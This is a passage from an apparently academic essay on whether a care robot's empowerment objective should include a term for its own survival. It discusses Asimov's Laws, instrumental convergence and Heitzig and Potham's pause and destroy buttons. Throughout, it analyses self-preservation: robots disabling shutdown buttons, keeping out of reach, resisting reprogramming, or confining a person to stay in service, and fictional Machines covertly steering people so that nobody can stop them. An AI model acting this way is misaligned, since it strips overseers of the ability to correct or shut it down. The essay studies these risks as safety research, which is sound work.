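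The same runs should measure resistance to shutdown. The person would have a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot could disable either one, as in Heitzig and Potham's mathematical analysis. The experimenter would count how often it did so and record its distance from the person, since the shutdown simulation suggests that a robot can avoid being switched off just by staying away. Shutdown tests on language models could not replace these runs, because those models do not have human empowerment as their objective, and researchers dispute whether their resistance reflects self-preservation or unclear instructions.

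The experimenter could then compare upkeep and resistance at every setting of horizon, spares and dependence. If the robot goes for service only at settings where it also disables the buttons or keeps out of reach, adjusting those settings will not produce upkeep without resistance. If at some settings it goes for service and leaves both buttons working, designers could start from those settings.

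## What is gained and lost by dropping the robot's own term?

Nobody seems to have compared how two otherwise identical robots look after themselves when only one has a self-term. The choice between w = 0 and a positive w therefore rests on arithmetic and a few experiments with agents that only partly resemble a care robot.

If a robot has 5 bits of empowerment, weighted by 0.2, its working state adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 bit to the score at every step, as much as the woman in the wheelchair gains from the corridor door.

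### Counting one breakdown twice

With γ at 0.99, the woman loses 1 bit of empowerment at every step after a permanent breakdown, for a discounted total of 99 bits. A human term with the same γ already includes this whole loss. The robot's own term adds another 99 bits for the same breakdown, although nobody has lost anything more.

Dropping the robot's own term changes how much of a person's empowerment the robot may take for its own upkeep. Without the term, the robot would take at most 1.98 of her 3 bits for an hour to cut its risk of permanent failure by two percentage points. With the term, the limit is 3.96 bits, provided that the upkeep doesn't reduce the robot's own empowerment. That is more than she has, so the robot would shut her in one room with no choices.

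Salge and Polani come close to conceding the point when they describe the robot's empowerment as a "meta-heuristic" for human empowerment, meaning a rule of thumb for achieving something else. A designer who could compute long-run human empowerment directly would not need the robot's own term.

In practice, a designer may be unable to compute the human term over the longer horizon. At γ = 0.9, the human term counts the same breakdown as a loss of only 9 bits. Adding the self-term raises this to 18 bits, still far below the 99 bits of the longer horizon. Double counting then partly corrects for a horizon that is too short. But if a software update lets the robot plan further ahead, the self-term's weight w stays the same, and the double counting then overstates the loss.

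The self-term can also cover abilities that the model of the person misses. A model that records only the woman's position gives no value to the lift mechanism in the robot's arm. But the robot senses its own arm, so a worn lift would lower the robot's empowerment and give it a reason to seek repair. However, it would have the same reason to maintain a joint that is of no use to anyone.

### The obsolete robot

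Suppose the woman gets a new robot that does everything the old one did. The old robot's dock stands in the hallway and blocks her way to three of her eight destinations. Her empowerment is 3 bits if the old robot is retired and log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if it stays.

With w = 0.2, the old robot's score is about 3.3 if it stays and 3 if it goes, so it stays. It would stay for any loss to her below 1 bit per step, which means up to half of her destinations. With w = 0, the scores are 2.3 and 3, so the robot goes. It would not accept any loss to her in order to keep running.

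A long horizon makes the self-term worse here. Suppose the old robot could prevent its permanent retirement by confining her to one room for a while. At γ = 0.99, its future operation adds 99 bits to the score, and confinement takes 3 bits from her each hour. The robot would keep her there for up to 39 hours.

An old robot is still useful as a reserve, and the human term already includes that value. If the new robot is out of service for one hour in fifty, the old one adds an average of 0.02 bits per hour to her empowerment. A robot without a self-term would therefore stay as long as it reduced her empowerment by less than that.

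A more serious reply is that the robot has to know it is obsolete. If it wrongly believes that the woman would still lose 1 bit without it, it will behave exactly like the robot with the self-term, even though w is zero. But evidence can correct this mistake. A month in which the new robot opens every door should bring the estimate of d down to zero, whereas no observation about the woman would change w.

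Dropping the term also gives the robot no reason to leave if standing in a corner takes nothing from the person, because its score is the same whether it runs or not. Under Heitzig and Potham's soft rule, the robot would sometimes stay even at a small loss to her.

The example also assumes that running has no value for the robot itself. Someone who thought a robot had interests of its own would reject that assumption. But they would then want to protect those interests, and the number of distinct outcomes the robot can bring about is a poor measure of them.

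### When the robot's gain is a person's loss

A robot and a person often act on the same things, and if one fully controls where a trolley stands, the other has no control over it. Salge and colleagues, summarising work by Philippe Capdepuy, report that some shared environments resemble zero-sum games, in which one agent can gain empowerment only at another's expense. In others, agents that each maximise their own empowerment all end up highly empowered.

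In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) produced both patterns with two simulated pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each pendulum sensed only its own angle, could apply a limited torque at its hinge, and maximised its own empowerment. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were closer, both could reach the upright position together, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum would have.

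The researchers then had the right pendulum maximise the left one's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum now got upright over a much larger range of strengths, including some at which it could not when each pendulum maximised its own empowerment. The more torque the right pendulum had, the weaker the left one could be and still get upright.

A robot strong enough to lift a person is closer to the unequal pair of pendulums than to the equal one, which is a reason for caution about a self-term. But the pendulums show only the extremes, because each one's score included either its own empowerment or the other's, never a weighted sum of both. With a weighted sum, if the robot gains one bit and the woman loses one, the score changes by w − 1, so the exchange lowers the score at any w below 1. At w = 0.2, the robot has to gain more than 5 bits for each bit it takes from her. A very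 capable robot might find many such exchanges, though a simple one rarely will.

A self-term can also reward a robot for controlling the person. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) describes a dungeon game opponent that maximised its own empowerment while minimising the player's. When it could push and heal, it pushed the player into lava, then healed them enough to keep them alive but not enough to let them escape. It pushed the player into lava because of the negative weight on the player's empowerment. It healed them because of the self-term, since it could still affect a living player. With less weight on its own empowerment, it let the player die. No care robot would have that negative weight, but one with a self-term and a sensor for people nearby would also count moving them about among its options.

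Setting w to zero removes the reward for such control but does not limit the robot's power. The robot could still gain power through what Heitzig and Potham call "inadvertent power seeking". For example, a robot that does research and reports its findings might produce results that only it can understand, and so gain more power than the people it works for. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is growing too.

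The helper's own freedom may also be useful to people. In another simulation by Shah and colleagues, 99 members of a flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the rest, while the others lined up and lost their freedom of direction. For robots this would be no loss in itself, but a robot that gives up its freedom to serve one person now may be unable to help with something else a minute later. A human term should include that loss of help if its horizon is long enough.

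### Choosing the weight

Nobody has derived a value of w from first principles. In the dungeon game, Guckelsberger and colleagues set the weights by hand: 0.5 for the opponent's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for the opponent's influence on what the player senses. With these weights and a ranged weapon, the opponent stayed in its half of the arena and shot the player only if the player came in. When the researchers doubled the negative weight and cut the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, the opponent became a "daredevil" and chased the player. They see this variation as an advantage because game designers want different characters. But someone buying a care robot would not want its willingness to take risks for her to depend on a weight chosen by intuition.

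A weight that suited one robot would not suit another. A manufacturer might fit finer controls and sensors that double the number of distinguishable positions for each of ten joints. If the robot can set the joints independently within its horizon, its empowerment rises by 10 bits. At w = 0.2, it would then accept a further 2 bits of loss to people at every step to stay in operation, although it might be no more useful to them than before.

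The designer still has to make arbitrary choices after dropping the term. Heitzig and Potham's objective and decision rule contain seven adjustable parameters, including two discount factors and a setting for how strongly the robot protects the least powerful people. But these parameters mostly determine how to balance people, times and risks, whereas w determines how much people should give up for a machine.

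The best answer to the objection that w is arbitrary is to treat it as a tool and tune it. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) summarises research by Sorg and colleagues on the "optimal reward problem". An agent with limited reasoning may do better at its real task by pursuing a suitably different reward instead of the real one. By analogy, a designer could test robots with many values of w and keep the value that leaves people with the most options in the long run. That value may be zero if the robot plans well.

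This would justify w only for the conditions of the trials. The designer would value the robot's survival as a means, but the robot's objective would reward survival for its own sake, even after the robot became obsolete.

### A cheap warning signal

Such a tool is needed because looking far ahead is difficult. If the person and the robot can each choose among five actions, each has 125 possible sequences of three actions and nearly ten million sequences of ten. Faster approximations exist, but they still require predicting what people will do next week and what the robot will be able to do for them.

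The robot's own empowerment over the next few steps is easier to estimate than the woman's, because the robot doesn't have to work out what she can perceive or do. Salge and Polani point out that a falling value can alert the robot that it is approaching destruction or a loss of control. They separately suggest that self-preservation might be a short-term proxy for long-run human empowerment, since a robot has to keep working to prevent harm later. The warning signal would be one way for such a proxy to work.

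On open floor, a robot that can reach sixteen positions within its horizon has 4 bits of empowerment. Near the edge of a staircase, eight of those positions are over the stairs, and all eight lead to the same state, with the robot broken at the bottom. That leaves nine distinct outcomes, or about 3.2 bits, so the robot's empowerment drops by about 0.8 bits before it falls. The woman's options may not change at all over the same few steps, so a human term with the same short horizon would not reflect the danger. At w = 0.2, the drop in the robot's empowerment lowers the score by about 0.17 bits, enough to justify a detour that briefly reduces the woman's empowerment by 0.1 bits.

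Empowerment works well as a signal for hazards that close off options gradually, but less well for a battery that delivers full power until it is empty. Guckelsberger and colleagues had the same problem in their game, where a wounded character could often do everything a healthy one could. With a short lookahead, the character's empowerment did not drop as its health fell. They fixed this by hand, making an action's chance of success proportional to the character's remaining health. They note that a long enough lookahead would make this link unnecessary, but the self-term was meant to spare the robot from looking that far ahead.

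The signal also produces false alarms. It fell in the narrow passage that separated the person-following robot from the person, even though there was no threat of damage.

### The proxy at a short horizon

The recharging example tests the self-term under the conditions meant to justify it. Recharging reduces people's empowerment by 2 bits for one step and cuts the risk of permanent failure by 0.02. At γ = 0.9, people's expected gain is only 0.36 bits, so the self-term has to make up the other 1.64 bits for the robot to recharge.

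If the robot discounts its own future empowerment like everything else, each bit of w × robot empowerment adds only 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 bits to the value of recharging. The product must therefore exceed 1.64/0.18, or about 9.1 bits, for the robot to choose recharging. For a robot with 5 bits of empowerment, w would have to be above 1.8, so one bit of its empowerment would count almost as much as two bits of a person's. Once obsolete, the same robot would accept a loss to people of up to 9.1 bits per step to stay on, which is three times the woman's empowerment.

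Even this is generous, because it assumes that the robot keeps all its own empowerment while it charges, and a docked robot can do little. If docking removes more than 18% of that empowerment, the self-term loses more during the charge than it gains from the lower risk, so no weight on the self-term is large enough.

The self-term works better when the human term is almost enough on its own. If we again assume that docking leaves the robot's empowerment intact, the product needs to be only about 1.1 bits at γ = 0.97, which a weight of 0.22 would provide. At γ = 0.99, the self-term isn't needed. A discounted self-term can therefore correct a horizon that is slightly too short, but at γ = 0.9 it would need a weight that few people would accept.

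This objection does not apply to an immediate danger signal, because a fall in the robot's empowerment now counts in full, whatever γ is. But the fall still has to be large enough. To make up 1.64 bits at w = 0.2, the robot's own empowerment would have to drop by 8.2 bits, and it has only 5. So the defence works for precautions against visible hazards that take little from people, such as the detour around the stairs, but fails for upkeep that takes a lot from people to prevent a remote fault.

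### Middle courses

A designer can get much of the benefit of a warning signal without a term for the robot itself, for example by having the robot learn the long-run human value of each state. This is possible with Heitzig and Potham's measure for one setting of its uncertainty parameter, because the value of a state then depends only on human power in that state and the discounted value of the states that may follow.

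Suppose a state's value is a plain sum of the woman's bits over time, discounted at γ = 0.99. A state in which she has 3 bits for ever is then worth 300, and one in which she has 2 bits for ever is worth 200. A worn state with a 2% chance of leading at once to permanent breakdown, worth 200, and otherwise to the 300-point state, leads on average to a value of 298. A robot that has learned these values can see the danger by looking only one step ahead, although the losses lie far in the future. The values are hard to learn because breakdowns are rare, and Heitzig and Potham leave estimation in large worlds to later work. Learned values can also go out of date. If the robot learned the value of a full battery while the woman needed its help, it might keep charging after her new robot arrived, until it had relearned the value.

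The designer could get a simpler signal by applying the dungeon game's hand-made link to the human term, modelling the robot's help as less reliable when its battery is low. At half charge, the corridor door in the model would open on only half of the tries, and a failed try would leave the woman where she was. Her calculated empowerment would fall from 3 bits to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, and the robot would detect that loss at once. The model would be deliberately inaccurate, so the robot might recharge too early. But if a replacement could open the door just as well, the robot's battery level would not affect her empowerment, and the signal would disappear.

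Fixed routines need even less computation because they require no forecast. A manufacturer can programme the robot to dock at 20% charge and to request a service every six months, and the woman can know in advance what it will do. Such a routine will sometimes send the robot away when she needs the door most urgently, so it should give way when following it would cause a large immediate drop in the human term. Somebody also has to cancel the routine when the robot becomes obsolete.

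The designer could also make the self-term end when the robot stops being useful. One way is to multiply w by the robot's estimate of d, but the self-term was meant to make that estimate unnecessary. Another is for a care service to set w to zero when it retires the robot. But if the robot plans ahead with the self-term included, it will count that change as a future loss and have a reason to prevent it. To avoid this, the designer could have the robot count the self-term only for the present step and plan further ahead with the human term alone. A fall in the robot's own empowerment near the stairs would still lower its score, but its retirement next month would not. In the confinement example, the robot would no longer take 3 bits from the woman to secure its future, since only 1 bit of its own would be at stake in any one step.

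Heitzig and Potham also mention using human power as a constraint on some other goal. The robot could then pursue its self-term only through actions expected to leave people with at least as much long-term power as they would have if their power stayed at its present level. If the woman had 3 bits of power with the hallway clear, the old robot could not put its dock there permanently. If the dock was already in the way, the present level would be 2.3 bits and the robot could leave it there. A robot without a self-term would have a reason to move it.

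## How does instrumental self-care differ from Asimov's Third Law?

A designer who wants a robot to look after itself, but never at people's expense, has an older model to copy. Instead of giving the robot's survival a weight, the designer can rank it below everything that the robot owes to people. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov did this with his Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, has an engineer count them off on his fingers:

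1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. It must protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's Three Laws rank people's safety above obedience, and obedience above self-protection. This ranking avoids the worst faults of a self-term, which leads a robot to take options from a person whenever its own gain is large enough. A robot under the Three Laws never harms or disobeys anyone just to save itself, so the woman in the wheelchair could retire the old robot in her hallway just by telling it to go.

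The Third Law requires a robot to protect itself whether or not anybody needs it, unless doing so conflicts with people's safety or orders. Instrumental self-care includes no such duty, so self-protection can disappear when nobody needs the robot, but it can also go further than the Third Law allows.

Asimov's 1981 explanation of his laws is closer to instrumental self-care than the Third Law itself is. As Salge and Polani report, he argued that the laws were nothing new, because people already expect any tool to be safe, to do what they want and to last. A kitchen knife needs a handle that keeps the hand off the blade, an edge that cuts, and steel that does not snap. People want strong steel for their own use, not for the knife's sake. But a knife cannot detect whether its owner still needs it, so the manufacturer makes every knife strong. The Third Law similarly makes robots durable before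 anyone knows where they will work. A robot that can correctly estimate what people would lose without it does not need this general rule.

### The same cases under both

| Case | Under the Three Laws, the robot | With instrumental self-care, the robot | More protective of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is obsolete | protects itself until someone orders otherwise | has no reason to protect itself | Three Laws |
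| Someone orders it to destroy itself for no reason | obeys, unless this would harm a person | has a reason to refuse if people need it | Instrumental self-care |
| It must scratch one person or let all robots perish | lets the robots perish | scratches the person | Instrumental self-care |
| A spare can take over without a gap | protects itself as usual | has no reason to protect itself | Three Laws |
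| A hospital relies on it | resists shutdown only if a patient would come to harm | has a reason to resist even if patients would lose only options | Instrumental self-care |

When nobody needs a robot, the Third Law protects it better than instrumental self-care does, which can be an advantage. If a woman has a spare robot ready, she loses nothing when the one she is using falls down the stairs. A robot whose human term includes only her would therefore take no care on the stairs, and her landlord would have to pay for a new one. The designer could correct this by including the landlord's options, but the Third Law protects the robot without requiring anyone to list the people who would pay.

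The two differ more sharply in how the robot responds to orders. Suppose a teenager tells the care robot to roll down the stairs. Under the Three Laws, it must obey unless the fall would hurt somebody or leave the woman in danger. With instrumental self-care, it has a reason to stay put, because the woman would lose its help and the teenager would gain almost nothing. Most owners would prefer the robot to stay put. But the same reasoning applies to the woman's own orders. If she tells the robot to stay beside her until its battery dies, the Three Laws require it to stay, whereas the human term favours going to the dock by about 21 bits to 1.

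Da Costa and colleagues expect the robots they describe to do whatever makes people better off, even against explicit orders. They suggest limiting what such robots can do until the robots understand well enough what is good for people. A term for human empowerment gives obedience some value, since an order that the robot reliably follows is one more thing a person can bring about. Being able to have the robot destroyed is also one of that person's options. But the robot would weigh obedience against everything else the person could do, whereas Asimov's ranking always puts obedience above the robot's survival.

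In Salge and Polani's thought experiment, a robot must choose between scratching a person and letting all robots be lost. Asimov's ranking of the laws forbids the scratch whether one robot is at stake or a billion. If the robot instead adds up the options people would lose, the number of robots matters, but far fewer are needed to justify the scratch than the thought experiment suggests. Suppose the scratch takes 0.1 bits from someone for an hour, and the loss of the care robot takes 1 bit from the woman for five hours, until a spare arrives. At γ = 0.99, her loss comes to about 4.85 bits, compared with about 0.1 for the scratch, so the robot should scratch a person even to save only itself.

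By this measure the scratch might not count as a loss, since it hurts without closing off any options. The First Law covers pain, which a count of options leaves out. Salge and Polani say that their measures are not a complete account of ethical behaviour, and pain is one of the gaps a designer would have to fill by other means.

The Third Law is also narrower because it covers only the robot's own existence. Suppose a shelf is about to fall on a robot that gives a paralysed man 5 bits of empowerment. A second robot, which gives someone else 1 bit, could push the first one clear but would be hit instead. Under the Third Law, the second robot must keep away unless someone orders it to help or the man would come to harm. Without a self-term, the second robot values both robots by how much empowerment people would lose without them, so it should save the first.

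In the hospital, the Third Law has little effect on whether the robot keeps running. Suppose a robot is carrying blood to the operating theatres, and a technician orders it to shut down during an operation. The order overrides the Third Law, but the robot must keep running under the First Law because the patient could bleed to death. If the robot carried library books instead, nobody would come to harm, so the Three Laws would require it to shut down. A robot scored on people's options would still take into account that shutting down would leave people without the books.

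### A robot with a strengthened Third Law

In *Runaround*, two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, have one modern robot, Speedy. The solar cells that protect their station from the heat are failing, and the engineers need selenium to repair them. Donovan sends Speedy to the nearest selenium pool, seventeen miles away, without saying that the task is urgent. Five hours later, Speedy has not come back, and the engineers find it circling the pool.

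Powell works out that the robot's brain applies the laws as pushes of different strengths, so self-protection and obedience can balance. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its manufacturer strengthened the Third Law to protect it. Donovan's casual order produced only a weak push to obey. Gas near the pool corrodes iron, so the danger grows as the robot approaches, and at a certain distance the two pushes cancel.

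Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls the robot towards the pool with strength 4 at every distance, and the danger pushes it away with strength 8 divided by the distance in miles. The forces balance at 2 miles, so the robot stays at that distance. If the gas becomes twice as dangerous, the balance moves out to 4 miles, and if the order becomes twice as strong, it moves in to 1 mile. In Asimov's story, the engineers see this effect when they throw a chemical that releases more gas near Speedy. The robot runs towards them, but drifts back to its circle as the gas disperses.

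Powell walks so far into the sunlight that he cannot return alone, and the First Law overrides both the Second and the Third. An old robot comes to rescue him, ignoring his order to stay away, and then Speedy carries him to the shade. The engineers later send Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and Speedy returns in 42 minutes.

A strict ranking would have sent Speedy into the gas, since obedience comes before self-protection. It would also send a robot as expensive as a battleship into danger for the most trivial errand, so the manufacturer had good reason to strengthen the Third Law. But the manufacturer chose one strength for every situation, and that strength was wrong on Mercury. Any fixed weight on the robot's survival has the same problem. The person-following robot that avoided a narrow passage was a milder case.

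A robot scored on the engineers' options over the next few days would gain nothing by circling the pool, because circling brings back no selenium. It would compare the pools and choose the one with the best chance of getting selenium back in time. If only the dangerous pool existed, it should go in even at poor odds, since the engineers would die without the selenium and preserving the robot would no longer help them. Donovan's tone would make no difference as long as the robot's model included the failing cells. If the robot looked only a few minutes ahead, however, selenium that arrived within the hour would not raise its score, and it might never set out.

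### Self-preservation from the First Law alone

A defender of the Three Laws could say that the strict reading of the scratch case ignores the half of the First Law that forbids a robot to let people come to harm by doing nothing. People would surely come to harm if every robot disappeared. Asimov (1950) took this argument much further in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot*.

The story takes place in 2052, when four computers called the Machines direct the world economy. Small errors have begun to appear. A steel company has produced too much, and work on a canal is two months late. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, suspects that a society of powerful people opposed to the Machines is ignoring their instructions, and he plans to outlaw the society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, believes that the Machines are making the errors on purpose.

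Calvin argues that because the Machines work for everyone, the First Law forbids them to let humanity as a whole come to harm. In her view, economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely future cause is the destruction of the Machines. She concludes, "Their first care, therefore, is to preserve themselves, for us." The Machines do this by steering the economy so that their opponents lose influence. One man loses his factory and another loses his post on the canal, but both can still earn a living.

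Calvin derives the Machines' self-preservation from people's need for them, not from the Third Law. Instrumental self-care does the same, except that it counts lost options where Calvin counts harm. If the Machines protected themselves only under the Third Law, they would have to obey an order from Byerley to shut down. But self-protection that follows from the First Law takes precedence over orders, as the First Law did when the old robot on Mercury kept walking towards Powell. Calvin concludes that nobody can stop the Machines.

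Asimov's Machines are gentler than a robot that adds up human power in bits would be. According to Calvin, they can harm someone only minimally, and only to save a greater number of people, whereas a plain sum sets no limit on what one person may lose. But the First Law is more permissive about taking control away from people. The Machines learn how far each executive tends to depart from their instructions and adjust the instructions so that his disobedience still leads to the result they calculated. As far as this works, he no longer steers the outcome. The First Law allows this because he comes to no harm, but it would lower his score on a measure of human power.

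Byerley objects that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic forces, the climate and war had always decided that future. If she is right, people have as much say with the Machines as without them. By that measure alone, d would be about zero, and the Machines would have no reason to preserve themselves. The case for them has to rest on the peace and prosperity they provide.

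Nobody in Asimov's story can check the Machines' calculation. The Machines came from ten rounds of design in which each artificial brain helped design the next, and the research director says no human can inspect them. When Byerley asks one of them about the steel figures, it answers that the matter cannot be explained. Even Calvin admits she is guessing. If the Machines greatly overestimated the damage their loss would do, they would still remove their opponents.

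### Later versions of the Third Law

Da Costa and colleagues sketch a similar derivation in mathematical form. Their robot starts with a single strong preference, that a person suffer little harm rather than a lot. It is initially indifferent to everything else, including its own existence. It then learns from experience whichever further preferences best support the person's well-being. It would learn to obey after observing that disobedience harms people, and it might learn to protect itself in the same way.

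Making the robot indifferent to its own existence is much like setting w to zero. But the robot could learn to prefer existing, and that preference, like the learned value of a full battery, could persist after the robot is no longer useful. The robot would then act as if it had an ordinary Third Law.

Asimov's ranking of obedience above self-protection is also hard to derive in this way. Da Costa and colleagues include it in their version, but disobeying an order harms people now, losing the robot harms them later, and which harm is greater depends on the order and the robot. In the example of the teenager on the stairs, a robot that had learned only to minimise harm could reasonably put its own survival first.

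In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) instead let a robot protect itself as long as it also allows a smooth transfer of control to people. For example, a delivery robot that starts to slide on an icy ramp could brake immediately and then hand the controls to a remote operator. Locking its wheels and shutting the operator out might keep the robot just as safe, but would not meet the condition. Under the Third Law, people regain control by giving an order, which is of little use to an operator who has no time to work out what the robot is doing. A human-empowerment term favours a smooth handover only when the robot expects it to give people more options.

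*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reversed the order of Asimov's Second and Third Laws. At Google DeepMind, the team used a language model to choose tasks for 53 robots in four office buildings. Over seven months, the robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers. The model's written "constitution" placed a robot's duty to protect its own existence after the ban on injuring people but before its duty to obey. Ahn and colleagues explain that people might ask for tasks that would endanger the robots, and that for the time being the robots needed more protection from people than the reverse.

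A broken robot collects no data, so instrumental self-care would often lead to the same refusals as the Third Law. But the Third Law concerns only the robot's existence, so it would still apply on the last day of the project, or if the researchers wanted to find out how much weight it takes to break the robot's arm. A robot that counted the researchers' options would have no reason to protect itself in either case.

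Ahn and colleagues also removed the clause about inaction from the First Law, because their robots could do so little. Calvin's argument depends on that clause, since a robot with no duty to prevent harm cannot conclude that it must survive to prevent it. The AutoRT robots therefore had an explicit rule to protect themselves, but no way to derive one from people's need for them.

Salge and Polani chose to measure options partly because robots in 2017 could not interpret rules in ordinary language. Language models have weakened that reason, though they still make mistakes. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, point out that a hand-written constitution like AutoRT's covers too few unusual dangers, so they had models generate rules from pictures of risky scenes and hospital injury reports. With the best generated constitution,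 a model agreed with people on 84.3% of the questions in their safety benchmark, more than with any human-written one. A designer who replaces the human term with a written Third Law doesn't have to estimate d, but has to rely on a model to interpret words such as "protect" and "harm".

AutoRT's rules put a robot's own existence above orders, but they affected only which tasks the language model proposed or rejected. Ahn and colleagues gave the model sample answers that contain five rejections, none of which was based on self-protection. The robots also paused whenever the force on a joint became too high, and a person could disengage any of them with a physical emergency button. The button did not depend on the constitution, so a robot could not refuse to stop.

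## Does self-preservation return once people depend on the robot?

A robot more capable than AutoRT's might be able to lock or unplug its emergency button. Without a term for itself in its objective, it has no reason to do so for its own sake, but it may gain a reason if people rely on it.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to survive

Omohundro predicted something like this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), before Heitzig and Potham proposed their measure. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection, that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

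Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called a similar idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one of these, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Bostrom adds that an agent designed to place no final value on its own survival would still, under fairly wide conditions, value survival to some degree as a means. A robot with w set to zero is almost exactly such an agent.

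The robot doesn't need to fear death to preserve itself. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" for this reason, noting that people file tax returns without a drive to do so. He also notes that for software that can copy itself, preserving a particular body may matter little, as long as something with the same goals carries on. This fits the spare robot in the corridor. But a change of goals can then be as bad as destruction. The care robot would have a reason to resist being reprogrammed by the woman's son if it expected the new program to leave her with fewer options.

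*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gave the claim a mathematical form by proving conditions under which the best behaviour for most goals is to keep options open, in particular when somebody can shut down or destroy the agent. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar extended the result to trained agents with a counting argument. Suppose a robot can accept shutdown or carry on and settle into any of nine other lasting states. If shutdown is best for a goal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the nine states produces a goal for which carrying on is better. Since there are nine such swaps, goals that favour carrying on outnumber goals that favour shutdown by at least nine to one.

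Krakovna and Kramar need simplifying assumptions for this. Turner and colleagues caution that learned behaviour is rarely optimal, and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### What the critics dispute

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent that does pursue power may pursue only a little. Showing that AI systems threaten humanity would require showing that they would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish this.

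In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to choose. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving the agent's current desires. The second bias supports part of Bostrom's thesis and is also why the care robot might resist reprogramming.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. A surviving agent could usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Survival is therefore at least as good for it as destruction, and an agent with random goals is more likely to choose survival. But survival may be no better than destruction, as for a robot that nobody needs.

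The limits appear when an agent has to choose between different kinds of power. In a three-outcome version of an example from Tarsney, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that is happy with anything except one bad outcome prefers the first option, because it raises its chance of being happy from 80% to 100%. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 60% chance instead of 50%. We can't say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

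Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts the most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world with many other powerful agents, where seeking power is risky. A care robot in a flat is an agent of the second kind.

### When the goal is people's power

These arguments try to predict what an agent will do when its goals are unknown. A robot that maximises human power has a known goal, so we can work out directly when it would resist a person who wants to stop it.

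Thorstad's objection relies on agents having several values that hold each other back, and this robot has only one. If locking a button raises its score, nothing else in its objective counts against doing so unless a designer adds it. But the robot's one value is the power of the people whom Thorstad's opponents expect an AI to disempower, so it has no reason to preserve itself in ways that it estimates would leave people with less power overall.

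Tarsney also leaves open when one agent's power comes at another's expense. When a group orders pizza, each person can have complete control over the toppings if all the others would give way. But if people want different things and will not defer to each other, one person's power comes at least partly at the others' expense. A switch that the robot can disable is an example, because the woman can rely on it only if the robot leaves it alone.

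### From goals to a score

Heitzig and Potham's analysis of such switches depends on how their measure turns goals into a score. The robot first estimates a person's chance of attaining each possible goal, discounted for delay. If the woman is sure to reach the laundry in five steps, and each step multiplies the value by 0.99, her attainment C is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The estimate accounts for the robot's own behaviour, so it includes routes through doors that the robot will open for her.

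Heitzig and Potham then combine the attainments into her individual power, in bits:

I = log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all goals

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Squaring the attainments favours reliable outcomes. When the faulty wheelchair controller takes the woman to her chosen room only half the time, each of the four rooms contributes a quarter, the sum is 1, and her power on one try is 0 bits. Her empowerment in the same situation was 1 bit. If she ended up in one of the four rooms at random whatever she did, her power would be −2 bits, which Heitzig and Potham interpret as "nature" having all the power.

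Next, the robot combines the power of everyone it affects:

P = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the robot protects people who have little power. With ξ at 1, two people with 3 bits each give a total P of 2 bits. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, P falls to about 0.9. At this setting, giving more power to one other person who also has 1 bit cannot make up for taking away someone's last bit, however large the gain. At ξ = 3, even unlimited gains for seven such people would not make up for it.

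Finally, the robot converts P at each future step into a penalty of 2^(−ηP), weights the penalties by the discount factor γ, adds them up and averages over possible futures. A lower average means people have greater long-term power. The parameter η sets how strongly the robot avoids periods of low power. Another parameter sets aversion to uncertainty, and Heitzig and Potham fix it at 1 when they analyse the switches.

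For a single person, ξ and η matter only through their product, k = ξη, and each step contributes

−2^(−k × bits)

to the score. With k at 1, this is the score from the coma pill example, minus one divided by the number of goals. Because it penalises the loss of a person's last few options most heavily, such an agent, in Tarsney's terms, mainly seeks the power to prevent the worst outcomes. For a person who relies heavily on a robot, losing it may be one of them.

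### Two buttons

In Proposition 10 of their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider one person and one robot with a pause button and a destroy button. Pausing is reversible and destruction is permanent. While the robot is active, it can leave both buttons disabled, enable only the pause button or enable both. While paused, it cannot enable or disable either button.

The person's usual power is y bits while the robot is active and x bits while it is paused. Each working button adds one bit, because she can choose whether to use it, so with both enabled she has y + 2 or x + 2 bits. If she destroys the robot, she is left with x bits, because there is no longer a robot to control.

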